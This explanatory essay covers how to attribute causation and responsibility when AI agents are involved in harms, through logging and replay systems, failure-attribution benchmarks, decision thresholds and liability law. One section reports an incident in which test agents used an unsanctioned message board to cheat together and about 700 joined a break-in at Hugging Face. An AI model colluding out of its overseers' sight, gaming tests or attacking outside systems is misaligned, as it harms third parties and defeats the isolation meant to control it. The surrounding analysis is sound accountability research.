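After an accident involving several companies' agents, each company has a reason to dispute the others' logs. Audita addresses this by having every agent sign its messages. Each message records its author, the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. The system seals messages in batches so that anyone can later detect altered or missing ones.

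The investigator then defines the harm, for example as a robot coming within half a meter of a person. Audita works back through the verified messages that led to it, in three stages:

- **Did the effect arrive?** Audita drops any command whose intended effect never reached the outcome. If two agents told a robot to speed up but a lock blocked the second command, only the first remains.
- **Did the outcome depend on it?** Audita tests the remaining messages with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and gives each a degree of responsibility, so two commands that were each enough for the accident score 1/2 each.
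- **Does replay confirm it?** Audita removes each proposed cause and runs the events again. It reports the cause only if the harm disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.

Audita also treats failures to act as possible causes, if someone had already registered a duty to act. The final report separates duty, breach, causation and harm. An agent that faithfully passed on a bad order may have caused an accident without breaching any duty. Another agent may have breached a duty by skipping a required check, even if the outcome would have been the same.

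When records are missing, Audita works out the grade for every way of filling the gaps that fits the surviving evidence, and reports the lowest and highest grades as an interval. Suppose either of two commands could have caused a crash on its own, but the record of the second is missing. The first command's grade is 1/2 if the second was sent and 1 if it wasn't, so its interval is 1/2 to 1. In 450 tests with deleted records, the interval always contained the true grade.

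These numbers are degrees of responsibility, not probabilities. Suppose the triage patient's disease was treatable and her doctor follows every label he reads, but the hospital has lost the record of whether he read this one before discharging her. The label's degree of responsibility is 1 if he read it and 0 if he didn't, so the interval is 0 to 1. This doesn't mean the label is half responsible or that there is a 50% chance it caused her death. The hospital would still have to choose between skeptical and credulous attribution.

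#### How well it worked

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving math word problems. A planner directed three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and measured each method's error as the sum of the differences between its responsibility scores and the true ones.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |
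| Audita, with the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over different groups of agents | 0.223 |
| Audita, without duties | 0.408 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward Audita because Du and Chen calculated the "true" scores from registered duties and the same kind of responsibility formula that Audita uses. By those scores, at least 95% of the failures had two responsible agents, a solver that made an error and an aggregator that should have caught it, so a judge that names one culprit cannot get those cases fully right. Without duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so much of its advantage depends on someone writing good duties in advance. Changing only the standard for judging duties changed who was found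 culpable in 69.8% of cases. Shapley values also beat Audita when the agents ran on the smallest model.

In 300 simulated robot accidents that had no culprit, Audita identified no culprit, while the language-model judges named one in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker because an agent had failed to send a required halt. Audita identified the omission every time, but the judges named an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the responsible agent as a suspect. The judges used an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, so newer models may do better. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or production systems.

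#### What it assumes

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun every component exactly. If they can't, replay gives only statistical evidence.
- Agents and people influence each other only through the recorded channel. When 31% of the coordination took place elsewhere, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it never assigned too much.
- Nobody has stolen a signing key, so a signature shows who really sent the message.

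A hospital would struggle with the first two because it cannot rerun a doctor's decision, and a nurse may tell the doctor something in the corridor that is never logged.

Even with all three assumptions, a record can prove only so much. Du and Chen consider rules that decide whether an agent breached a duty by looking only at its own messages and the information it received. Ideally, such a rule would clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. But if an agent follows all its duties and still makes an honest mistake that causes harm, the rule would have to both clear it and catch it, so no rule can meet both requirements. Catching every harmful mistake would also require knowing the right answer to the task itself.

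Du and Chen conclude that the record alone can prove that an agent followed its registered duties, but cannot always prove that it breached them. An agent that followed its duties may still have caused the harm. If the triage software correctly applied its approved scoring rule to the data it received, the log can show that it did not breach its duties. The autopsy is needed to determine whether the label was medically wrong.

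Audita is also limited by computing time, because it checks every combination of possible causes. This takes about a second for eight messages and a minute for 14. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) samples the combinations at random instead, which allows much larger models. But this method needs a complete causal model to start with. Several models may fit the same data, so faster computation does not solve the identification problem.

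### Finding the error from a log alone

Investigators often have a log but cannot rerun the system. Several research groups have tried using language models to read such logs and find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which is built from 184 failures of multi-agent systems. The task is to find the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for cause with a correct action as the baseline. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for finding the exact step.

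Scores have risen a good deal since then. The following results come from papers published in October 2026. People carefully designed the hand-crafted system, which produces longer logs, while an algorithm assembled the others.

| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing how errors spread (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
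| Checking how agents use information (Guo and colleagues) | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.8 directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Asking Claude Opus 5 directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces which steps relied on earlier ones and whether a later step corrected the error. It then asks a language model whether fixing each of up to four suspect steps would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the points where one agent uses another's information, to distinguish an agent that misread a correct result from one that passed on another agent's mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues,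 2026) gives models the logs and asks them directly to attribute the failure.

The best scores for finding the step are therefore 54.0% on generated systems and 39.3% on the hand-crafted one. The second score is less certain because the percentages Zheng and colleagues report imply a test set of only 28 hand-crafted logs, so 39.3% would mean 11 correct answers.

None of these methods reruns the system with the error corrected, and the three experts who wrote the answer key did not either. They spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and judging which correction would have worked. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion. A perfect score would show that a method agrees with the experts, who could be wrong about the counterfactual.

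A failure may also have several reasonable explanations. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this is often the case, and that tests with a single correct answer have made language models look worse at attribution than they are. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a checking or supervising role stayed silent through the decisive error, but the answer key listed a different agent as responsible.

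Researchers can be more certain which step was wrong when they inserted the error themselves. On three sets of runs with inserted errors, Guo and colleagues identified the step with the error between 56.6% and 80.9% of the time. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so these figures might not apply to real accidents.

Who&When also shows how much replay matters to Audita. Its logs are static, so Du and Chen could test only a reduced version of Audita that reads logs without replay or signatures. This version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly worse than the language-model judges they compared it with. An investigator can reasonably use a log-reading model to decide which steps to replay first, but its answer alone is weak evidence that a particular step caused the harm.

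### What has to be recorded

Replay is possible only if someone kept the right information before anyone knew there would be an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and the companies using their systems should keep. The main items, applied to the triage case, are as follows.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Prompts, patient data and other inputs | Whether the system received the note about fainting |
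| Outputs of every component, including any written reasoning | Where the fainting disappeared |
| Exact model version, settings and random seeds | Whether engineers can repeat the run |
| Tool versions, errors and the state of each tool | Whether the patient database returned complete data |
| Times and user identifiers | Whether the doctor signed the discharge before the label appeared |

Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its output, so it should be read with some caution. Ordinary logs also omit some information that Audita needs, such as which earlier messages an agent was acting on and what effect it intended. Storage is not much of an obstacle, since a signed message in Audita takes up 393 bytes and the record of a whole incident about 118 kilobytes.

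Privacy is a bigger problem, since the most useful logs contain patients' data and users' private messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the full versions for investigators who ask. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. A family that first suspects the software two months after a death could find the log gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs longer where accidents are more likely or more serious, and extending storage once an investigation begins.

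To replay a serious incident, investigators may need the same model version, the surrounding code and the original computing environment. Developers can protect their secrets by giving investigators access on site or through a restricted connection. If a developer has deleted the model version, investigators can still read the log of its actions, but they cannot test how it would have acted under different conditions.

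None of these records shows what the doctor would have done without the label. A hospital could collect some evidence by asking doctors to enter a provisional decision before they see the label. If the doctor had planned to admit the patient and changed his mind after reading "low risk", the label probably caused the discharge. If he had already planned to send her home, he would probably have done so without the label, although a high-risk label might have changed his mind. The extra step would take time in a busy emergency department, so a hospital might reserve it for patients whose risk is borderline.

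## Skeptical and credulous attribution

Suppose the hospital has read the logs, replayed the software and interviewed the doctor, but still can't tell whether he would have kept the patient if the software had labeled her high-risk, or whether her disease was treatable. All four contexts from the original table fit the evidence, and the label she actually received was a but-for cause of her death in only one of them.

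Skeptical attribution requires an action to be a cause in every context consistent with the evidence, while credulous attribution requires it to be a cause in at least one. A skeptic would not attribute this death to the label, but a credulous decider would. If an autopsy and an interview showed that the disease was treatable and that the doctor followed the label, both would attribute the death to it. If a log showed that the doctor signed the discharge before the label appeared, neither would.

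A skeptic who declines to call the label a cause also declines to say "The label did not cause her death," because that too is false in one of the four contexts. So the skeptic's refusal to call the label a cause doesn't mean the label was harmless.

The terms "skeptical" and "credulous" come from nonmonotonic logic, the study of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you will probably conclude that Tweety can fly, but take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Such conclusions rest on rules of thumb, which sometimes conflict. In the field's standard example, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. These rules support two consistent sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon was a pacifist and one in which he was not. A skeptical reasoner accepts only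 what is true in every such set, and so has no opinion on whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a credulous reasoner accepts what is true in at least one.

Taken literally, the credulous rule would let someone conclude both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not, and likewise both that the label caused her death and that it did not. Credulous attribution avoids the contradiction by applying the rule only to the claim that the action was a cause. This restriction is a choice about which mistake to risk, and logic alone does not justify it.

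### Certain and possible causes

Causation researchers use the same pair of rules under other names. In *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) consider investigators who know what an agent did but not how its surroundings reacted. An action "certainly causes" an outcome if it is a cause in every possible run of events that ends in that outcome, and "possibly causes" it if it is a cause in at least one such run.

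In their example, a robot sends a message from place 0 and then moves to places 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Places 1 and 2 are risky, so the robot may become vulnerable when it enters either, and it then stays vulnerable. At the end of the trip the robot is vulnerable, but nobody knows where that happened, and three runs fit the evidence.

| Does entering place 1 make it vulnerable? | Would entering place 2 do so? | Is the move to place 1 a cause? | Is the move to place 2 a cause? |
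|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan and colleagues count an action as a cause if it made the outcome permanently true, or if it made such an action possible. In the last row, the robot became vulnerable at place 2, and it could get there only through place 1, so both moves were causes. The move to place 1 therefore certainly caused the vulnerability, while the move to place 2 only possibly caused it. Neither the message nor the final move is a possible cause.

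So a skeptic can reach a firm verdict without knowing which run took place. But this verdict depends on counting a step as a cause even if it only made a later step possible. If the definition excluded such steps, neither move would be a certain cause, although one of them must have made the robot vulnerable.

Khan and colleagues also require that at least one run fit the evidence. Without this condition, contradictory records would make every action a certain cause, because no run would fit them and anything is true of every member of an empty set. An investigator whose logs contradict each other has to resolve the contradiction before applying the skeptical rule.

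Checking every run is slow because the number of runs can double with each uncertain step, so 20 such steps can produce more than a million runs. Khan and colleagues instead turn a question about a sequence of actions into an equivalent question about a shorter sequence, and repeat this until the question is only about the starting facts. Their method assumes that actions happen one at a time, so it would need changes to handle many agents working at once.

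The distinction is older than their paper. *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) defines "certain" and "possible" actual causes and applies them to Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. If we know only that both threw and that the bottle broke, each throw is a possible but not a certain cause, because we don't know whose rock arrived first.

Some definitions of responsibility are themselves credulous. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must keep a plant alive and doesn't know whether it will rain. In the paper's weaker sense of responsibility, the robot is responsible for the plant's death if it could have prevented it, given how its surroundings would have responded. But a record shows only how the surroundings responded to what the robot actually did. When investigators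 have only that record, the paper holds the robot responsible if at least one pattern of responses consistent with the record would have let it save the plant.

Under this definition, the system would be responsible in the triage case if the doctor might have been someone who follows labels and the disease might have been treatable. Investigators can rarely rule out these possibilities, so they would seldom clear the system. De Giacomo and colleagues also define "inexcusable" responsibility, which requires that the agent had an alternative that would have been at least as good whatever the surroundings did, and better in the actual case. A correct label would probably meet this condition, unless some doctors do worse with correct labels than with wrong ones.

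### Averaging over contexts

Neither rule considers how likely each context is. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does, because it multiplies the action's degree of responsibility in each situation by the probability of that situation and adds up the results. In their version of the rock-throwing example, Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely before she throws:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility is 0.
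- Both rocks will hit at the same moment, so it is 1/2.
- Her rock will hit first, so it is 1.
- Billy will not throw, so it is 1.

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. Given the same four situations, a skeptic would clear her because of the first, and a credulous decider would blame her because of any one of the other three.

This calculation uses the probabilities Suzy assigned before she threw, not what investigators learn afterward. If a video later shows that the rocks hit together, her degree of responsibility is 1/2, but her degree of blame is still 5/8. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds a blank has a degree of blame of 0 even if he fires the bullet that kills the prisoner.

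For the triage label, beliefs before and after the death give very different numbers. Suppose the developer expected one in every 1,000 low-risk labels to go to a patient with this disease. The earlier calculation with three kinds of doctor found that the wrong label kills 56% of such patients, so the degree of blame for one low-risk label, relative to the developer's beliefs, is 0.056%. Once a patient with the disease has gone home and died, the probability that the label killed her is 70%. The family needs the 70% figure, while the 0.056% figure is more useful for judging the decision to release the software. Although 0.056% is small, a million such labels would kill about 560 people.

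Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used what a person believed before acting, should have believed, or believes afterward. Software may have no beliefs in the relevant sense, so anyone who calculates its degree of blame also has to decide whether to use the developer's beliefs or the hospital's.

Investigators should use everything they know now to decide whether the label caused the death. Halpern notes that if we assign probabilities to the possible causal models and contexts, we can calculate the probability that one event caused another. This probability can differ from the average degree of responsibility. For example, when the two agents deleted the database at the same moment, each command was certainly a NESS cause of the loss but had a degree of responsibility of only 1/2.

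Urbaniak and colleagues take a weighted average over the possible choices of which facts to hold fixed, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definition requires only one choice that makes the outcome depend on the action. They describe one person who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump, and another who drops one 200 feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the pump. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts both people as causes of the fire. The average can give the second person a lower score because the fire depended on a fluke. However, the analyst chooses the weights, so two analysts can disagree about the score even if they agree on every fact.

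### How probable is probable enough?

Now suppose that, after considering all the evidence, the investigators think there is a 70% chance that the doctor followed the label and an 80% chance that the disease was treatable. The label was a but-for cause only if both are true. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, the doctor followed the label in 70 and the disease was untreatable in 20. If all 20 are among the 70, the label was a but-for cause in the other 50. If none are, it was a but-for cause in all 70. The probability that the label was a but-for cause is therefore between 50% and 70%.

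The probability would be 0.56 if the two facts were unrelated, but they may be related. A patient whose disease is at an early, treatable stage may look healthy, so a doctor might send her home whatever the label, which would push the probability toward 0.5. A doctor might also discharge a patient regardless of the label because he can see that nothing more will help her, which would push it toward 0.7.

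Is that enough to blame the label? It depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of a false attribution, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that the label was the cause. Attributing the death to the label has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and declining to do so has an expected cost of pM. Attribution is better if

(1 − p)F < pM, which means p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. It is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.95 if a false attribution is 19 times as bad as a missed one.

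One hospital may need several thresholds for the same death. The threshold t might be 0.1 for deciding whether to recheck other patients with low-risk labels, because a false attribution wastes some staff time while a missed one could lead to another death. For deciding whether to publicly accuse the developer of killing a patient, t might be 0.95. The hospital can recheck the patients and decline to make the accusation without contradicting itself.

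The original rules, which ignore probabilities, are extreme cases. Someone who attributes a harm only when certain acts as if one false attribution were worse than any number of missed ones. Attributing a harm whenever the action might have caused it amounts to acting as if false attributions did not matter.

### When the range includes the threshold

Suppose we know only that p lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, whether from the reasoning above or from the bounds on the probability of necessity (PN). Attributing is better if L is above t, and declining is better if U is below t. Otherwise the better choice depends on p, and the two rules disagree again. A skeptic declines because p might be below t, and a credulous decider attributes because p might be above it.

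A third option, minimax regret, is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra expected loss from a choice compared with the better choice for the true value of p.

1. If we attribute and p is below t, the regret is (1 − p)F − pM, which equals (F + M)(t − p). It is largest when p = L.
2. If we decline and p is above t, the regret is (F + M)(p − t). It is largest when p = U.
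3. Attribution has the smaller worst regret if t − L < U − t, which means that t is below (L + U)/2.

So we compare the midpoint of the range with the threshold. For the triage label, the midpoint is 0.6.

| Threshold t | Relative cost of the mistakes | Skeptical | Credulous | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Missing a cause is 9 times as bad | Attribute | Attribute | Attribute |
| 0.5 | Equal | Decline | Attribute | Attribute |
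| 0.65 | A false attribution is about 1.9 times as bad | Decline | Attribute | Decline |
| 0.95 | A false attribution is 19 times as bad | Decline | Decline | Decline |

At a threshold of 0.5, the skeptic declines to attribute the death to the label only because L equals t instead of exceeding it. Even if p is as low as 0.5, attribution has no greater expected loss than declining, and for any higher value its expected loss is lower. A skeptic who asked whether the label was "at least as likely as not" to be the cause, instead of "more likely than not", would attribute the death to it.

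The midpoint comes from minimizing the worst regret and is not an estimate of p. Using it doesn't require assuming that every value in the range is equally likely, and it differs from the 0.56 we get if the doctor's behavior and the disease are unrelated. Other cautious methods give slightly different answers. If we minimized the worst expected cost instead, we would compare (1 − L)F with UM and attribute the death to the label if the threshold were below about 0.58, rather than below 0.6.

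### Problems with each rule

In the firing squad with one live bullet, a skeptic clears all ten marksmen because each fired a blank in some possible context. But one of them killed the prisoner, so if "cleared" means "did not do it", one of the ten verdicts is wrong. A credulous decider blames all ten and is wrong about nine.

Knowing the probabilities doesn't solve this problem. Each marksman has a 10% chance of having fired the bullet, so a threshold of 0.5 also clears everyone. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, clearing everyone is better than blaming all ten, because it results in one mistake instead of nine. Blaming all ten is better only if a missed attribution is more than nine times as bad as a false one.

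A skeptic can still say that somebody in the squad killed the prisoner, because that is true in every context. If the marksmen are ten AI agents run by one company, this may be all a victim needs to know. It isn't enough if each agent belongs to a different company, and courts have developed special doctrines for unknown wrongdoers.

The skeptical rule also rewards people for losing evidence. Suppose an autopsy shows that the patient's disease was treatable, and a note in her record says that the doctor discharged her only because of the label. The skeptic attributes her death to the label. If the hospital loses the note, the remaining evidence no longer rules out that the doctor would have discharged her anyway, so the skeptic no longer attributes her death to the label. Losing a record can add possible contexts but cannot remove any, so it can turn a skeptic's "yes" into a "no" but never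 the reverse.

Under the credulous rule, losing evidence can change the answer from "no" to "yes". This removes the incentive for an accused party to destroy records, but it can punish someone who had no control over them. If the hospital loses a log proving that the doctor signed the discharge before the label appeared, the software's developer has to pay because the hospital was careless. It would be fairer to resolve the doubt against whoever had a duty to keep the record. The decider would then apply the credulous rule to a hospital that lost its own log and the skeptical rule to a developer that had no access to it. This is a reasonable way to decide who pays, but it would be a confusing explanation of why the patient died, because the label would count as a cause when judging the hospital but not when judging the developer.

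Both rules are vulnerable to far-fetched possibilities. A developer can always suggest that a nurse persuaded the doctor to send the patient home before he looked at the screen. Unless the evidence strictly rules this out, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it defeats a skeptical attribution. Likewise, a remote possibility that the label mattered is enough for a credulous attribution. Such possibilities matter less to a decider who uses a threshold, since a context with a probability of 0.001 can change p by at most 0.001.

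### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, one of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

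Most of those 700 agents were probably not individually necessary for the break-in. Greenblatt writes that after one agent found a way to obtain data, hundreds of others were using it within hours. If one of those hundreds had stopped, the rest would presumably have continued. Most of the activity also came from a single internal OpenAI model, so many near-copies could have done the work of any agent that dropped out.

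The agent that set up the message board and the agent that worked out the method are better candidates. But according to OpenAI, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so another agent might well have set one up. Other agents were looking for ways into Hugging Face, and one of them might have found the same method a little later. A skeptic could therefore clear all 700 agents one at a time. A credulous decider could blame all 700, including any that only repeated what others had already done, because each might have contributed something the rest needed.

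The degree of responsibility doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on how many participants the attack needed, which nobody has established. If the attack needed at least 100 participants and all 700 were interchangeable, one agent's participation would become decisive only if 600 others had stayed out, so each agent would score 1/601. If the attack needed all 700, each would score 1.

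InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) states that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. If this is true of the break-in, the agents' ability to communicate was a but-for cause, because the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had kept them isolated as it intended. An investigator can reach that conclusion without deciding whether any particular agent was necessary. It is also more useful for preventing another attack than a finding about one agent, since removing one agent would probably have changed little, while closing the channel between them might have stopped the attack.

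The answer could be different for a smaller part of the harm. If only one agent copied a file, and no other agent would have copied it later, that agent was a but-for cause of its loss. Greenblatt and his colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Someone could use such transcripts to trace which agents relied on whose work, and so separate the agents that contributed to the break-in from those that arrived after it succeeded.

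### Compensation for nuclear weapons workers

An American compensation scheme has applied a form of credulous attribution for more than 20 years. Congress created it in 2000 for people who became ill after making nuclear weapons. When the cancer rules took effect in 2002, a successful claimant received $150,000 and medical benefits. Under eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002), which were still in force in July 2026, the Department of Labor pays if radiation at work is "at least as likely as not" to have caused the worker's cancer, which means a probability of at least 50%.

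The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) defines the probability of causation as

extra risk from radiation / (baseline risk + extra risk from radiation).

This is the same as 1 − 1/RR, so it equals PN if exogeneity and monotonicity hold.

Officials can't calculate this figure exactly. They often don't know how much radiation a worker received, and much of the evidence on the risk from a given dose comes from Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs. They therefore calculate a range of possible values and use the 99th percentile, which they are 99% sure is higher than the true figure. The Department of Health and Human Services explains that this helps avoid turning away workers whose cancers radiation probably caused. In the terms used above, the scheme attributes the cancer to radiation if U is at least 0.5. It is less credulous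 than the original rule, which would pay every worker whose cancer radiation might have caused.

The scheme's attribution is also credulous when officials have to choose between explanations. If they know where a cancer has spread but not where it started, they calculate the probability for each likely starting place and use the highest. They do the same when more than one risk model could apply to a leukemia.

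Using the upper limit makes a large difference. *Implications of Claimant-Favorable Approaches Used in Dose and Probability of Causation Calculations* (Merwin, Stewart and colleagues, 2008) calculates the best estimate for a typical claim that only just qualifies. The last column of the table applies the formula for t to these figures to show how much worse a missed attribution would have to be than a false one to justify paying someone on the best estimate alone.

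| Cancer | Best estimate when the upper limit is 50% | Required ratio of M to F |
|---|---|---|
| Leukemia (most types) | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| Lung, in someone who never smoked | 11.8% | 7.5 |
| Stomach | 6.0% | 15.7 |

It is hard to see why failing to compensate a victim of stomach cancer should be over four times as bad as failing to compensate a victim of leukemia. The ratios differ because the estimates for stomach cancer are more uncertain, which puts the upper limit further above the best estimate. Under a credulous rule, compensation is therefore most generous when the estimates are most uncertain.

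By September 2007, the scheme had approved about 30% of claims. Merwin and colleagues thought that radiation had caused at most 1 or 2% of cancers among Department of Energy workers, so most of the payments probably went to people whose cancers had other causes. They also wrote that there was "essentially no chance" that a refused claim involved a cancer caused by radiation. The 99th percentile alone does not guarantee this. If the best estimate for a stomach cancer claim just below the limit is about 6%, radiation caused about six in every 100 such cancers. Their statement also depends on the fact that officials deliberately overestimated the doses in nearly all the claims they refused.

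Even so, the scheme turns most people down. *Program Update* (Marion-Moss, 2026) reports that officials had completed 53,209 dose estimates by 30 July 2026. The probability of causation was at least 50% in 13,652 of them (26%) and below 50% in the rest.

A credulous rule is easier to defend here than in most disputes about AI because the government pays a fixed sum, so a false attribution costs public money but doesn't ruin anyone's career or reputation. The workers were also exposed while making weapons for the government, and gaps in monitoring their doses were not their fault. A hospital and a software developer could set up a similar fund for patients who die after a wrong label. Using the same rule to discipline the doctor would be much harsher, because F would then include harm to someone who may have done nothing wrong.

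The scheme also saves work by using bounds. Neton explains in *Dose Reconstruction under the U.S. Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act* that officials first make a rough estimate of the dose. If even the worst plausible dose leaves the probability below 50%, they refuse the claim. If a deliberately low estimate already puts it above 50%, they approve the claim. Only the claims in between need a full reconstruction. Neton estimates that this approach shortened the work on more than 90% of cases. However, claimants who receive a deliberately high estimate may see it fall when officials reopen the case, and many find this hard to accept.

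A hospital could work in the same order. With bounds of 0.5 and 0.7, it can recheck other low-risk labels at a threshold of 0.1, or hold back a public accusation at a threshold of 0.95, without knowing whether the doctor's decision and the patient's disease were related. At a threshold of 0.65, knowing this could change what the hospital does, so it would be worth interviewing the doctor again.

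## Proving causation in liability claims

A civil court normally applies a single threshold of proof, whereas a hospital can set a different one for each decision it makes after a death. In most American and English cases, a family that sues must show that the defendant's conduct or product "more probably than not" caused the death, meaning with a probability above one half. Under this standard, making an innocent defendant pay and turning away a genuine victim count as equally bad mistakes. Some countries require stronger proof. German judges, for example, must ordinarily be convinced that a claim is true, which takes a probability well above 51%.

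### Factual and legal causation

Lawyers distinguish factual causation from legal causation. Factual causation usually means the but-for test, with exceptions for cases in which two causes were each enough to cause the harm. Legal causation, which American lawyers call proximate causation, limits how far liability extends. Suppose a patient is sent home because of the low-risk label, and a bus hits and kills her on the way. The label was a but-for cause of her death, but traffic is not one of the dangers that make a wrong label risky, so her family would probably lose.

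The developer of the triage software might argue that the doctor's decision breaks the chain of causation between the label and the death. Courts tend to reject this argument when the later decision was foreseeable. The developer would struggle to argue that a doctor following a label was unforeseeable, because hospitals buy triage software so that staff will use its labels.

Factual causation is harder to prove here because it has two links. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the doctor followed the label and a 60% chance that the disease was treatable, and that the two are unrelated. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is 36%. The family would therefore win if the jury considered each link separately, but not if it considered them together. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew attention to this problem in 1977, and legal scholars still disagree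 about how to solve it.

### How courts came to look for a doubled risk

Often the only evidence that a product harmed a claimant is that it raises the rate of harm in people like her. American courts faced this problem after the government vaccinated tens of millions of people against swine flu in 1976 and some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that also occurs without vaccination. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, the vaccine caused more than half of the cases among vaccinated people, so it more likely than not caused any one of them. This reasoning applies the 1 − 1/RR rule with a threshold of one half.

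The rule became better known through lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that some parents blamed for birth defects. In 1995, the federal appeals court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. It added that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

That last step is a mistake. Suppose a triage system raises deaths from 10 to 15 per 10,000 patients. The relative risk is 1.5, and the share of deaths that we can attribute to the system from these rates alone is 5/15, or one third. The true share could be higher for several reasons:

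- The system may also save people. If it saves three patients in every 10,000, it must kill eight to produce a net increase of five. It then caused eight of the 15 deaths, or 53%.
- It may hasten deaths that were coming anyway. The rates count how many patients have died by a certain date. If the ten who would have died regardless died weeks earlier because of the system, it harmed all 15. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pressed this objection to the doubling rule.
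- The claimant may be unlike the average patient. An autopsy or a log may show that her disease was treatable and that her doctor relied on the label.

In a footnote, the Bendectin court allowed claimants to combine a relative risk below two with other evidence. A relative risk below two therefore means only that the statistics do not prove the case by themselves. A relative risk above two isn't conclusive either, because a log may show that the doctor signed the discharge before the label appeared.

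### All-or-nothing and proportional liability

Suppose each death is a loss of $3 million, the death rates are the only evidence, and the system neither saves anyone nor hastens deaths that would have happened anyway. Under the ordinary all-or-nothing rule, a family receives the full $3 million if the probability that the system caused the death is above one half, and nothing otherwise. Under proportional liability, every family receives $3 million multiplied by that probability. The table shows what the developer pays for every 10,000 patients when 10 would have died without the system.

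| Deaths with the system | Loss the system caused | Paid under all-or-nothing | Paid under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| 20 | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| 21 | $33 million | $63 million | $33 million |
| 30 | $60 million | $90 million | $60 million |

In the first row, all 15 families lose under the all-or-nothing rule, although the system caused five of the deaths. Proportional liability gives each family $1 million.

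The difference affects how much developers spend on safety. A $6 million repair that would prevent the five extra deaths is clearly worth making. It would save a developer $15 million in damages under proportional liability, but nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. Above the threshold, developers pay too much under the all-or-nothing rule. A developer whose system causes 11 extra deaths can save $63 million in damages by preventing just one of them, but then has no financial reason to prevent the other ten.

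Neither rule gives a developer credit for the lives its product saves. If families can use logs and autopsies to identify the deaths a system caused, its developer could owe large damages even though the system lowers the overall death rate. That could discourage hospitals and developers from adopting safer systems, unless the price of the software reflects the lives saved.

The main objection to proportional liability is that it makes defendants pay people they did not harm. In the first row of the table, ten families receive $1 million for deaths the system did not cause, while the five families it did harm receive only a third of their loss. Someone who thinks lawsuits exist to make a wrongdoer repair the damage to a particular victim will find both results wrong.

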